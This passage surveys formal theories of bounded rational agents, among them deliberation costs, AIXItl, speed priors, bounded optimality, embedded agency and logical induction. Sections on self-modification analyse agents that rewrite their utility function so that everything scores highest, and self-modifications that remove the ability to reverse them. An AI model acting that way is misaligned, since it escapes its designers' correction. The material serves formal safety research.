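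An agent with $\beta=10$ and a default that gives the left door and the safe option equal probability opens the door 64% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.837, and subtracting the deliberation penalty of 0.004 leaves 0.833. Always opening the door would raise the expected reward to 0.857 but also raise the penalty to 0.069, leaving 0.788. The agent therefore makes a mistake 36% of the time by AIXI's standard, even though its policy is the best possible once the penalty is included.

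The errors are biased towards the default. If the default took the safe option 90% of the time, the same agent would open the door only 16% of the time. Errors also become rarer as the stakes rise. With an even default and rewards ten times as large, the agent would choose wrongly about 0.3% of the time.

### Same choices, different calculations

The noisy agent opens the door 66% of the time, and the agent with deliberation costs opens it 64% of the time, so their choices look almost identical. Noise can also produce exactly the same choice probabilities as deliberation costs. Ortega and Braun credit the economist Daniel McFadden with showing that the Boltzmann rule follows if the noise on each value has an extreme value distribution.

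The two explanations still differ in what the agent expects. If noise of this shape causes the 64%, the agent values its choice at 0.902 on average, so it suffers from the optimizer's curse. If deliberation costs cause it, the agent has made no error about values, and the decision is worth 0.833 to it after subtracting those costs. An observer could tell which explanation is true by learning what the agent expects to receive, but not from its choices between these two options.

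Critics object that under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available. If a second safe option identical to the first is added, and the default is even over all three, the probability of opening the door falls from 64% to 47%, even though the new option offers nothing that the first did not. Ortega and Braun reply that adding an option may also change the default or $\beta$. If the two safe options split the default probability that the single safe option had, the agent again opens the door 64% of the time. But a specification then needs a rule for setting the default in every new situation.

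There is also a threat of infinite regress, because an agent that had to work out the best use of its limited resources would face a harder problem than an agent without limits. Ortega and Braun avoid this by not letting the agent reason about its own constraints. It searches at random until its resources run out, and the formula is an observer's description of the result. They compare this to drawing numbered balls from an urn and keeping the highest. In their example, with values from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best strategy is to stop after about 35 draws.

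They prove that the distribution of the best of $\beta$ draws approaches the Boltzmann rule exponentially fast as $\beta$ grows. This gives the formula only limited support, because both rules converge on the best option and therefore on each other. With few draws, they behave differently. An agent that draws twice at random from the left door and the safe option misses the door 25% of the time, whether the door is better by 0.057 or by 0.5. Under the Boltzmann rule, the larger gap would make mistakes much rarer.

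### Replacing every step of AIXI's calculation

For decisions over many steps, Ortega and Braun use one equation for both actions and percepts:

$$V(h)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_x Q(x\,|\,h)\,e^{\beta\,[R(x\,|\,h)+V(hx)]}$$

Here $x$ is the next action or percept, $R$ is the reward it brings, and $Q$ is the agent's default policy or its belief about the percept. Each point in the plan can have its own $\beta$. The equation becomes AIXI's $\max$ if $\beta$ is infinite for actions, and AIXI's average as $\beta$ approaches 0 for percepts. Exact planning is therefore a special case, and changing $\beta$ at a chosen point can specify a fault. The values also account for later choices in the plan being imperfect and taking effort.

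A nonzero $\beta$ for percepts makes the agent systematically optimistic or pessimistic. With $\beta=-1$, the left door's value falls from 0.857 to 0.78, and an otherwise exact agent then takes the safe option every time.

The cost in Ortega and Braun's theory does not measure computing time. Picking the factors of 82,717 from a thousand equally likely candidates has the same cost as picking the factors of 15 from as many, although the first calculation is much harder. Ortega and Braun leave how this cost relates to time and memory to future work. Their theory is therefore better suited to describing how often an agent misses the best option than to predicting which problems the agent will find difficult.

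### A limit on the size of the error

A designer who needs a guarantee may know only that errors never exceed some limit $\varepsilon$. In a single decision, the agent then loses at most $2\varepsilon$, whether the errors are independent, systematic or arranged to do as much damage as possible. For example, if each computed value is off by at most 0.02, the errors can close at most 0.04 of the 0.057 gap, so the agent always opens the left door. If the values can be off by 0.03, the errors can close a gap of up to 0.06, so the agent may take the safe option and lose 0.057.

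A guarantee for the first step may not last if the agent can change its own program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) splits each action into what the agent does in the world and which policy will choose its next action. This covers an agent that edits its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock.

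Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of evaluating actions by which an agent modifies itself. If an agent judges the future by the utility function it will have at that time, it has an incentive to adopt one that gives everything the highest score. If it assumes that its current policy will make all its future choices, it is indifferent to modifications and may damage itself by accident. They note that agents built on dualism typically have this second problem. AIXI fits the description, since its formula assumes perfect later choices whatever it does to itself.

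The third agent predicts how a modification will change its behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless for this agent. If its first policy is optimal, every later policy also picks optimal actions in the situations the agent actually reaches. A later policy that would choose badly in a possible situation has a lower expected value than one that would not, so an exact maximiser never selects it. The proof assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about percepts nor its utility function depends on the modifications.

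### Four imperfect agents

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if this third agent is imperfect. They define four kinds of imperfection:

- An *$\varepsilon$-optimizer* has correct beliefs and goals, but its expected total utility can be up to $\varepsilon$ below the best possible.
- A *misaligned* agent maximises exactly, but its utility function is off by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step.
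- An *ignorant* agent maximises exactly, but the probability it gives to any set of possible next percepts is off by up to $\varepsilon$.
- An *impatient* agent maximises exactly, but uses a discount factor $\gamma$ that is smaller than the correct one, $\gamma^*$.

Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 an agent can lose at most 10 in total. The table gives the most that each agent can lose from step $t$ onwards, as valued at step $t$. The last column uses a correct discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01.

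| Agent | Largest possible loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-optimizer | $\min\big(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\;1/(1-\gamma)\big)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| Misaligned | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 at every step |
| Ignorant | $2/(1-\gamma)-2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | 1.65 at every step |
| Impatient | about $(2\gamma^{*h}-1)/(1-\gamma^*)$ | 0.69 at every step, if the agent uses 0.89 |

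In the last formula, $h$ is the number of steps after which a reward has half its original weight for the impatient agent. The paper's short formula has the wrong sign in the exponent, but its full theorem agrees closely with the version here.

A constant limit on the loss can still be high. If the correct discount factor is 0.9 and the agent uses 0.8, it prefers receiving full reward for four steps and then nothing over receiving nothing for four steps and then full reward forever. That choice loses 3.1 of a possible 10 in correctly discounted reward, and the worst-case loss is 4.4.

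### Why errors of choice can compound

The limit on the $\varepsilon$-optimizer's error applies to its expected total utility as seen from the first step. At a discount factor of 0.9, utility at step 67 has about a thousandth of its full weight, so an error limit of 0.01 can allow a disaster that begins then.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does nearly this badly. One action always gives a utility of 1 and the other gives 0. The agent takes the good action for 66 steps, switching to a new policy at each step, then takes the bad action forever from step 67. Measured from the start, the loss is only 0.0096, so the agent counts as an $\varepsilon$-optimizer, but measured from step 67, it loses all the utility it could still gain.

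The other three agents maximise exactly, but by slightly wrong standards. An exact maximiser will reject a successor over a difference of 0.0096. Everitt and colleagues' theorem therefore applies to these agents by their own standards, and every later policy is optimal by the same beliefs, utility function and discount factor as the first. These standards are no further from the correct ones at step 67 than at step 1, so the possible loss is no larger.

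For the misaligned agent, an error of 0.01 per step can shift the value of any policy by at most 0.1. The agent may overrate its own policy by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so the policy it chooses can be at most 0.2 worse than the best. Errors in belief do more damage because they accumulate within each prediction. An error of 0.01 per step can make the predicted probability of an event ten steps ahead wrong by up to 9.6 percentage points. But the agent makes a new prediction from the actual history at each step, so this accumulation also restarts.

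Heavier discounting makes the $\varepsilon$-optimizer deteriorate faster. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on its loss takes about 917 steps to reach its maximum of 100. Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If people care as little about step 67 as the discount factor implies, they lose at most 0.01 and have no reason to worry. Tětek and colleagues are concerned about the case where designers care about the long run but use discounting to make the calculation manageable.

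### How much depends on self-modification

Tětek and colleagues' claim that agents that cannot modify themselves do not deteriorate is true only if such an agent stays within $\varepsilon$ of optimal at every step. Otherwise, a fixed policy could also consist of 66 good actions followed by bad ones forever, and it would be just as close to optimal at the start. The assumption is reasonable if the agent recalculates at each step using the same procedure, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Self-modification is dangerous because it can replace that procedure.

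The noise and choice models suggest that an agent needn't be unusually perverse to make such a replacement. Suppose an agent must choose between keeping a good policy and adopting the one that fails at step 67, and their values differ by 0.0096. With noise of 0.1 on each value, the agent picks the bad policy 47% of the time. Under Ortega and Braun's rule, with $\beta=10$ and an even default, it picks the bad policy 48% of the time. A default that strongly favoured keeping the current policy would make this much less likely.

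An agent that could still reverse the modification would probably be safe. By step 45, the coming loss is worth about 1, and the agent with $\beta=10$ would keep the bad policy less than once in 10,000 decisions. The main danger is therefore modifications that also remove the agent's ability to reverse them.

### What the worst case leaves out

A worst-case limit does not describe typical behaviour, but Tětek and colleagues show that independent errors need not cancel out. This is another instance of the optimizer's curse, since the agent selects the plans that its errors make look better. If the utility function is randomly too high or too low by $\varepsilon$ in each situation, there are environments where the expected loss is $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$, or 0.05 in the example, a quarter of the worst case. For random errors in belief, the figure is about 0.11, compared with 1.65 in the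 worst case.

They prove no such result for random errors of choice. Their $\varepsilon$ is a strict limit, so the model also excludes an agent that is usually almost exact but occasionally makes a huge mistake. They suggest using Ortega and Braun's approach to study agents with a full distribution of errors.

Even the limit for $\varepsilon$-optimizers holds only on average over possible histories. Suppose a certain first percept has probability 0.001, and the agent adopts a policy that behaves perfectly unless that percept occurs, in which case it loses all later utility, worth 9 at the start. The expected loss is 0.009, so an $\varepsilon$-optimizer with an error of 0.01 could adopt this policy and be ruined at the second step. These agents' errors can therefore concentrate in high-stakes situations, wherever a disaster is distant or improbable enough to lower expected utility only slightly.

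The model also keeps the agent separate from its environment, apart from the special action that selects its next policy. The agent can install any policy that has a name, it knows what each one will do, and nobody can step in to correct it. Tětek and colleagues cite *Embedded Agency* for the problem that an agent inside its world has no clear boundary, which makes self-modification hard to define. For example, a robot that overheats its processor by working in the sun has changed its future choices without selecting a new policy.

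Finally, the agent does not explicitly know its own $\varepsilon$. Tětek and colleagues point out that knowing it might not help in their model, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more reliably about its own limits would be more reluctant to modify itself.

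## Limiting time, memory and program length

Suppose that in the two-door example each report takes a second to read, and the agent has only one second. A program that reads source A's report opens the door A names and wins the prize 90% of the time. Reading B's report too would not improve its chances, because A's door remains the best choice even when B disagrees. A program that reads only B's report always takes the safe option and earns 0.8. The time limit therefore lowers expected reward only for the second program, by 0.1.

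A theorist who adds such a limit to AIXI has to decide whether it restricts the programs the agent may run, the hypotheses it considers or the machine it runs on.

### AIXItl and provable claims

Hutter first tried limiting the hypotheses by replacing the universal mixture with a mixture of environments that a program of at most $l$ bits can compute in $t$ steps. The agent still has to plan through every possible future, which takes about $2^l\times t$ operations for each one. He considers this agent useless in practice. In chess, for example, it is guaranteed to outperform only brute-force programs that use a tiny fraction of its time, and those play very badly.

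His second design, AIXItl, limits the agent's policies instead. It chooses among programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program $p$ outputs an action and a claim $w$, which is its estimate of the total reward it would earn from then on. AIXItl follows the program with the highest claim, so a useless program could win by always claiming the maximum. To prevent this, Hutter admits only programs that provably never overrate themselves:

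$$w^p(h)\le V^p_\xi(h)\quad\text{for every history }h$$

The value on the right comes from the full universal mixture, which has no limit on time or length. A program can approach this value from below but cannot calculate it exactly. It runs possible environments for a limited time, counts only those that have already reproduced the history, and outputs the reward they would give as its claimed value. If rewards are never negative, further computation can only raise this figure, so the claim never exceeds the true value.

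AIXItl prepares for its life in three steps:

1. It generates every binary string of length $l_P$ and checks whether the string is a proof that some program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs that have such a proof.
2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. It puts a timer on each remaining program. If a program has not produced a claim and an action after $t$ steps, AIXItl stops it and enters a claim of 0 with an arbitrary action.

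Then, at every time step, it runs all the remaining programs on the actual history, takes the action recommended by the program with the highest claim, and receives the next percept. Each program can reuse its earlier calculations.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a proof of length $l_P$ or less. Each decision takes on the order of $2^l\cdot t$ steps, because there are about $2^l$ programs and each runs for up to $t$ steps. If the programs were 100 bits long and each ran for a millisecond, one decision would take about three billion times the age of the universe. The proof search happens only once and takes about $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ steps. This is usually much longer than all the decisions together, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

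### How AIXItl can choose badly

The theorem compares claims, and a program with a lower claim can have a higher value. In the two-door example, suppose one program recommends the left door but has time to check hypotheses carrying only 90% of the total weight, so it can guarantee a value of only 0.9 × 0.857 = 0.771. Another program recommends the safe option and easily proves that it is worth 0.8. AIXItl takes the safe option, although the left door is worth 0.857.

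AIXItl can also abandon a good plan halfway. Suppose a program correctly claims 10 for a long plan, and AIXItl takes its first action. At the next step, the program runs out of time, so its claim drops to 0. Another program that can guarantee 2 takes over, and the agent never gets the 10. The first claim was true for an agent that kept following the same program, which AIXItl does not always do.

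Hutter also points out that a program must be able to continue from positions that other programs have created. This can be difficult, just as it is usually hard to take over another player's game of chess. He expects less trouble when the agent's life consists of loosely connected episodes, such as separate games, because a better program can then take over between them.

He also points out that some programs may act well without being able to justify their actions in time, and that others may never overestimate their own value but have no short proof of this, or no proof at all. He doubts that a complex policy could produce good actions without some process of justification, but accepts that the justification might not yield a provable estimate of value.

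### Priors that penalise running time

Solomonoff's prior depends only on a program's length, so a short program keeps its weight even if it takes longer than the age of the universe to print its next symbol. In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" that also penalises running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant with a simple formula:

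$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over programs $p$ that print the string $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps this takes. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. A 100-bit program that needs $2^{30}$ steps has the same weight as a 120-bit program that needs $2^{10}$ steps. Solomonoff's prior would give the 100-bit program about a million times more weight than the 120-bit one.

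Filan and colleagues prove that the strings no program can print within $t$ steps have a combined probability of at most $1/t$. If some program can produce the data quickly, programs whose running time grows faster than that program's come to contribute almost nothing to the data's probability as the data grow.

The penalty reduces accuracy only slightly when a fast program generates the data. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first $n$ symbols in $n^2$ steps. After a million symbols, its running time has lowered its weight by another 40 bits. This adds about 55 to the maximum number of wrong predictions, which is about 1,400 under Solomonoff's prior. The number of errors can keep growing, but at most in proportion to $\log n$. For random data, if a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time, the loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows them by at most the order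 of $\sqrt{n\log n}$. Leike adds that the average gap between the predicted and true probabilities shrinks to zero under the same condition.

Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both speed priors are computable, but slowly:

| | Schmidhuber's prior | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute in general | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time to compute along a sequence that a program generates in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |
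| Proven to predict deterministic sequences of that kind | Yes | Yes |
| Proven to predict random sequences with efficiently estimable probabilities | Open question | Yes |

Schmidhuber's prior is easier to compute because it is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to replacing $2^{-|p|}$ in the formula with $2^{-2|p|}$, which makes long programs negligible. In $S_{Kt}$, programs longer than $L$ bits can together contribute up to $1/L$, since a program needs at least one step to read each bit. A string of $n$ symbols may have a probability of only about $2^{-n}$, so a direct calculation has to consider programs of around $2^n$ bits. Under Schmidhuber's prior, programs longer than $L$ bits contribute at most about $2^{-L}$, so programs of around $n$ bits are enough. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) simplifies the task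 further by using only programs of one fixed length, which makes the prior finitely computable.

These priors are assumptions about the world more than about the agent. Schmidhuber argues in *The New AI* that if a machine generates our observations, it probably has limited resources too. An agent that accepts this argument and calculates the speed prior exactly makes no error by its own standards. It will be slow to recognise a pattern that takes a long time to compute, but so would any exact reasoner with the same prior.

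### The best program for a given machine

A chess program that searches every continuation will eventually find the best move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use this example to argue that the definition of rationality should include the machine the agent runs on. It would often be harder for the agent to work out how long it should think about a decision than to make the decision.

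They therefore optimise over whole programs. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that a machine $M$ can run, and $V(l,M,E)$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in the environments $E$, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M}V(l,M,E)$$

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess, although nobody knows which. Bounded optimality is therefore always achievable, unlike AIXI's standard. The agent only has to run the program once the programmer has found it.

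In a small example, an agent has three decision rules. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2, rule 2 takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. The agent can run several in a row, and when time runs out it uses the best answer it has found. The table compares some programs under different kinds of time pressure.

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Each second costs 0.05 | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
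|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Rule 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Rule 1, then rule 2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

With a known deadline or a fixed penalty per second, a single rule is always the best program. With an uncertain deadline, it can help to run a rule that gives a quick answer first, then a slower one that gives a better answer. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters, where the next letter may arrive before the machine has finished the previous one. At about six letters per minute, the best sequence of rules outperformed the best single rule by about 7% on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

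### A schedule for unknown deadlines

Finding the very best program is usually too hard, and a small change to the machine could make a different program the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program $l$ meets it if there is a constant $k$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and all sufficiently complex environments,

$$V^*(l,kM,n,E)\ge V^*(l',M,n,E)$$

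Here $n$ measures the complexity of the environment, $V^*$ is the worst result among environments of that complexity, and $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster. The program may be inefficient, but a faster machine would make up for it. Computer scientists also ignore constant factors when they compare sorting algorithms.

This slack makes it possible to build one program that works for any deadline. The program first runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and keeps its best answer so far. Suppose another program, designed for the actual deadline, answers after $T$ seconds. The first stage that allows at least $T$ seconds allows less than $2T$, and all the stages through this one add up to less than $4T$. On a machine four times faster, the program therefore finishes this stage before $T$. If the procedures in the stages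 are only asymptotically optimal, the machine must be faster still.

With the three rules above, the schedule runs nothing in the 1-second stage, rule 1 in the 2-second and 4-second stages, and rule 3 in the 8-second stage. On the faster machine, it produces rule 1's answer after 0.5 seconds and rule 3's after 2.75. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time up to 10 seconds, the schedule earns 0.55 on average, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. The best program on the faster machine would earn 0.58, so the schedule loses little by running without information about the deadline. On the original machine, the schedule would finish rule 3 too late and earn only 0.16.

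The program also needs a stopping condition. A signal that the deadline has arrived is enough. If each second of computation carries a fixed penalty and there is no signal, the designer has to supply a target quality at which the program stops.

AIXItl's guarantee has a similar form, but its speed factor $k$ is about $2^l$ and it concerns claimed rather than actual results. Russell and Subramanian remark that such a guarantee is worth having unless $k$ is enormous, which it is for AIXItl.

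### When the environment runs the agent

Bounded optimality still treats the machine as separate from the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation in stages. It first combines bounded optimality with a universal prior, so that an agent with fixed limits on time and memory chooses both an action and its own next program. It then lets the environment rewrite that program, and finally lets the environment run it.

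In the last version, the agent is a pattern inside the environment, like a group of cells in a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. If $\pi_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$, the value of a sequence of states is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\,|\,\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces the next state, $u$ is the utility and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$. The formula has no $\max$ over actions because the environment's processes determine everything the agent does. Someone outside the formula chooses only the initial program $\pi_1$. The best agent is the initial program of at most $l$ bits with the highest value.

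The limit of $l$ bits applies only to this first program. Afterwards, the agent can grow, shrink or disappear, depending on what the environment does to it. It also needs no separate time limit, since it can compute only as fast as the environment runs it.

Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in a cellular automaton. The agent's utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may need to learn about its surroundings to avoid the gliders.

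Orseau and Ring's model can include the side effects of an agent's computation. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses an example from the researcher Nate Soares, in which an agent can take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a huge calculation, and a thermometer triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argues that AIXI cannot account for the heat because it does not model itself as hardware. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations its hardware runs would learn how those calculations affect its surroundings. In Orseau and Ring's model, the heat is already part of the environment, so it affects the value of any program that attempts the calculation.

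Reasoning about one's own reasoning could lead to an infinite regress, but Orseau and Ring avoid this by comparing programs from outside. The best program reasons about itself only as much as is useful. They acknowledge that this leaves $\rho$ unsolved, since using the formula requires an accurate model of the universe.

### Mixing the computable measures

Another approach leaves the agent's ideal beliefs incomputable but looks for a procedure that approaches them. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) suggests calling a predictor universally reliable if it converges on every computable sequence, then extends the idea to computable probability measures. The probabilities in a probability measure add up to exactly one, whereas those in Solomonoff's universal distribution can add up to less, which caused the end-of-the-world problem in AIXI's original value formula.

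Mixing only the computable measures would be simpler, but no program can determine which machines compute one. A machine may print consistent probabilities for a long time, then print an inconsistent one or run forever without printing another. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that no limit-computable mixture of this kind exists.

In August 2026, Wyeth posted *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, which he developed with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter. The algorithm runs each machine in stages and treats the machine's outputs as constraints. It then chooses a definite measure that satisfies them, giving as much probability as possible to the strings that come first in dictionary order. If a machine has so far put the probability that the first symbol is 0 between 0.6 and 0.7, the algorithm uses 0.7. If the machine later narrows the range to between 0.62 and 0.64, the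 algorithm uses 0.64 instead.

If the machine contradicts itself or stops responding, the algorithm adds no more constraints and keeps its current measure, which is computable because it depends on finitely many constraints. If the machine does compute a measure, the constraints narrow the possibilities to that measure alone. The required mixture is a weighted sum of the resulting measures over all machines.

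Wyeth suggests this mixture as a reasonable alternative to the universal distribution for predictors and for AIXI. It beats every computable predictor in the long run and never assigns probability to the world's ending. It also weakens the argument that Solomonoff's distribution is the only natural prior. But Solomonoff's distribution still predicts better on some infinite sequences. Nobody had peer-reviewed the proof when Wyeth posted it, though he thought an error was unlikely.

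*An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* uses "anytime" to mean limit computable, which is weaker than the word's meaning in work on deadlines. An anytime planner usually gives better answers the longer it runs, and its designer can often measure the improvement. With a limit computable algorithm, nobody ever knows how far off the figures are.

An agent that stopped the algorithm after a fixed number of stages would have definite, limited beliefs. If it ran more stages, its beliefs would change without new evidence, because it would know more about what the machines compute. Bayes' rule does not cover this kind of change, which belongs to the study of logical uncertainty.

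### From a limit to particular mistakes

Bounded optimality describes the best a machine can do, but this does not determine which mistakes an optimal program makes. In the example with three rules and an uncertain deadline, running rule 2 alone and running rule 1 followed by rule 2 both earn 0.25, so both are optimal. If the deadline falls at 3 seconds, the program that runs only rule 2 has no answer, while the other has rule 1's. If it falls at 6 seconds, the program that runs only rule 2 has rule 2's answer, while the other still has only rule 1's.

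A reasoner may also be far from the best program for its machine. Russell and Subramanian cover one such case, an agent that has learned its rules and their quality from experience. If each rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best for its running time and each quality estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the agent loses at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$ compared with the optimal program. This bound limits the loss from wrong estimates but doesn't specify which estimates are wrong.

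AIXItl comes closer to specifying faulty reasoning. The choice of universal machine, logic, three limits and tie-breaking rule determines every mistake it makes. It undervalues whatever is hard to prove, and it drops plans when the value claimed for them falls. An observer could test whether an agent behaves this way, and people probably do not. Hutter sees a likeness to human thinking in how AIXItl proposes actions, estimates their consequences and picks the best. But people do not insist on proof, and they often overestimate the option they choose, whereas AIXItl never acts on an overestimate.

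Orseau and Ring's embedded agent can suffer any fault that the environment can cause, including lost memories and damaged code. But their formula does not divide the agent into memory, beliefs and a value calculation, and the agent's program need not even contain the utility function. We can therefore use the theory to show that one initial program does worse than another, but not to identify the step at which it went wrong.

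A limit specifies an agent's faults only when combined with the procedure the agent follows and what it does when it reaches the limit. For example, the agent in the discussion of value errors simulates the left door 12 times, counts the prizes and acts on the proportion it found. The limit of 12 and this procedure together determine how often the agent wrongly takes the safe option.

### The scratchpad problem

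In July 2025, Wyeth withdrew his earlier hope that AIXI's theory could directly address bounded rationality. AIXI has unlimited computation, so it never has to decide how to use limited thinking time, and it has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad. He credits this point to Abram Demski, who calls it the scratchpad problem.

In Schwarz's example, a person offered £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer, might pay a good deal for a calculator. AIXI would pay nothing for one, because the factors follow from what it already knows. Its formula also assigns no benefit to writing an intermediate result on paper, because doing so changes AIXI's percepts but gives it no new information.

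This follows from the theory's separation of learning from computing, which Hutter regards as one of its main insights. He notes that AIXI could easily decrypt a message from the public key alone. The key already determines the secret factors, so AIXI has almost nothing to learn, and the enormous calculation is no obstacle because AIXI has unlimited computing power.

Wyeth had tried to get around the problem with an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner, but he concluded that AIXI's computing power left little of interest to study. In the factoring example, the smaller factor, 181, takes only eight bits to write down, so AIXI could send the answer and leave the limited reasoner almost nothing to do. Wyeth also thinks that critics who want a full theory of limited agents inside their world are asking for a lot. A complete solution would be something like the best program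 for every physical machine, and even an approximate one would seem to solve AI in practice.

He still thinks that studying approximations of AIXI may help, and says this is roughly how researchers are meant to use the model. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, describes an approximation that has a use for more computing power. An agent cannot work out in advance what it would conclude with a faster computer, since that would require the faster computer. Hibbard's agent instead scores each past action by the discounted utility that followed, adds these scores to its history, and looks for the most probable program that explains both the world and the scores. It then uses this program to predict the value of its next actions, including actions that would give it more resources.

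Hibbard compares this to chess, where a known relation between search depth and playing strength lets a designer predict how well an improved program will play before building it. The agent would therefore value a scratchpad if it had learned from experience that scratchpads help. But finding the most probable program takes resources that grow exponentially with the length of the history. Hibbard says a real agent would also have to approximate this step, but does not specify how, so the agent's mistakes remain undefined.

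The scratchpad problem counts against using AIXI as a model of a limited thinker, but AIXI can still serve as a benchmark. The value of a limited program under the universal mixture is exactly defined, and AIXItl relies on that definition. An analyst can therefore compare a program's value with and without a scratchpad. If a person would find the factors of 82,717 in time with probability 0.6 using pen and paper, and 0.1 without them, the pen and paper are worth £50. Those probabilities depend on the person's factoring method, which the ten-second limit does not determine.

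## Specifying beliefs about calculations not yet done or possibly wrong

Someone with ten seconds to factor 82,717 may have to bet on the answer before finishing the calculation, or may finish and wonder whether they made a mistake. Either way, they have logical uncertainty: they are unsure of something that already follows from what they know. A reasoner with limited time needs beliefs of this kind, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow them.

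### Why probability theory rules out the doubt

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows its program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, and only an observation can settle that. They may also be unsure because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and they haven't yet worked that out, though they could by thinking.

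Probability theory can describe uncertainty about the coin toss but not about the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is 7. Then every true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies that the digit is 7, so a reasoner who obeys the law must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not 7, the reasoner must be just as sure that it is not. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. AIXI satisfies it, so it would gain nothing from using a calculator.

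The usual defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted, a bookmaker can set up such bets merely by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. By this standard, everyone who has not yet proved every theorem is irrational. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly argues that nobody can expect a reasoner's estimates to obey these laws when its computation is limited, because obeying them itself takes computation.

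### Running a calculation twice

An agent can still reason sensibly about a single calculation if it treats the answer as an unknown quantity. Suppose it wants to know whether a distant digit of π is 7, and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. It has a procedure that prints the right digit 95% of the time and otherwise prints one of the nine wrong digits, each with equal probability.

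The procedure prints 7. The chance of this was 0.95 if the digit is 7, and 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, if it is not. The printout therefore multiplies the odds by 171, from 1 to 9 to 19 to 1, which is a probability of 0.95. The effect of a second run depends on how its errors relate to those of the first:

| Second run | Probability that the digit is 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| Prints 7, with independent errors | 0.9997 |
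| Prints 7, with a 10% chance that it just repeats the first result | 0.994 |
| Prints 7, and always repeats the first result | 0.95 |
| Prints 3, with independent errors | 0.489 |

A second run adds no evidence if it always repeats the first, and even a 10% chance of repetition makes a remaining error nearly 19 times as likely as it would be with independent runs. This can affect the agent's choice. If it can either take a certain reward of 0.97 or bet on 7 for a reward of 1 if 7 is correct, it should bet only in the second and third cases in the table.

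The example avoids logical omniscience by leaving out the definition of π. An agent that knew the definition and obeyed every law of probability would start with a probability of 0 or 1, and no printout could change it. The example also assumes the figures 0.1 and 95%, and the relation between the two runs. A general theory has to explain how an agent could arrive at such figures for every calculation at once, including those related in ways it hasn't noticed.

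### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the argument from betting. In their version, a bookmaker can win some money from a rational agent, but no method that is quick to compute can win an unlimited amount.

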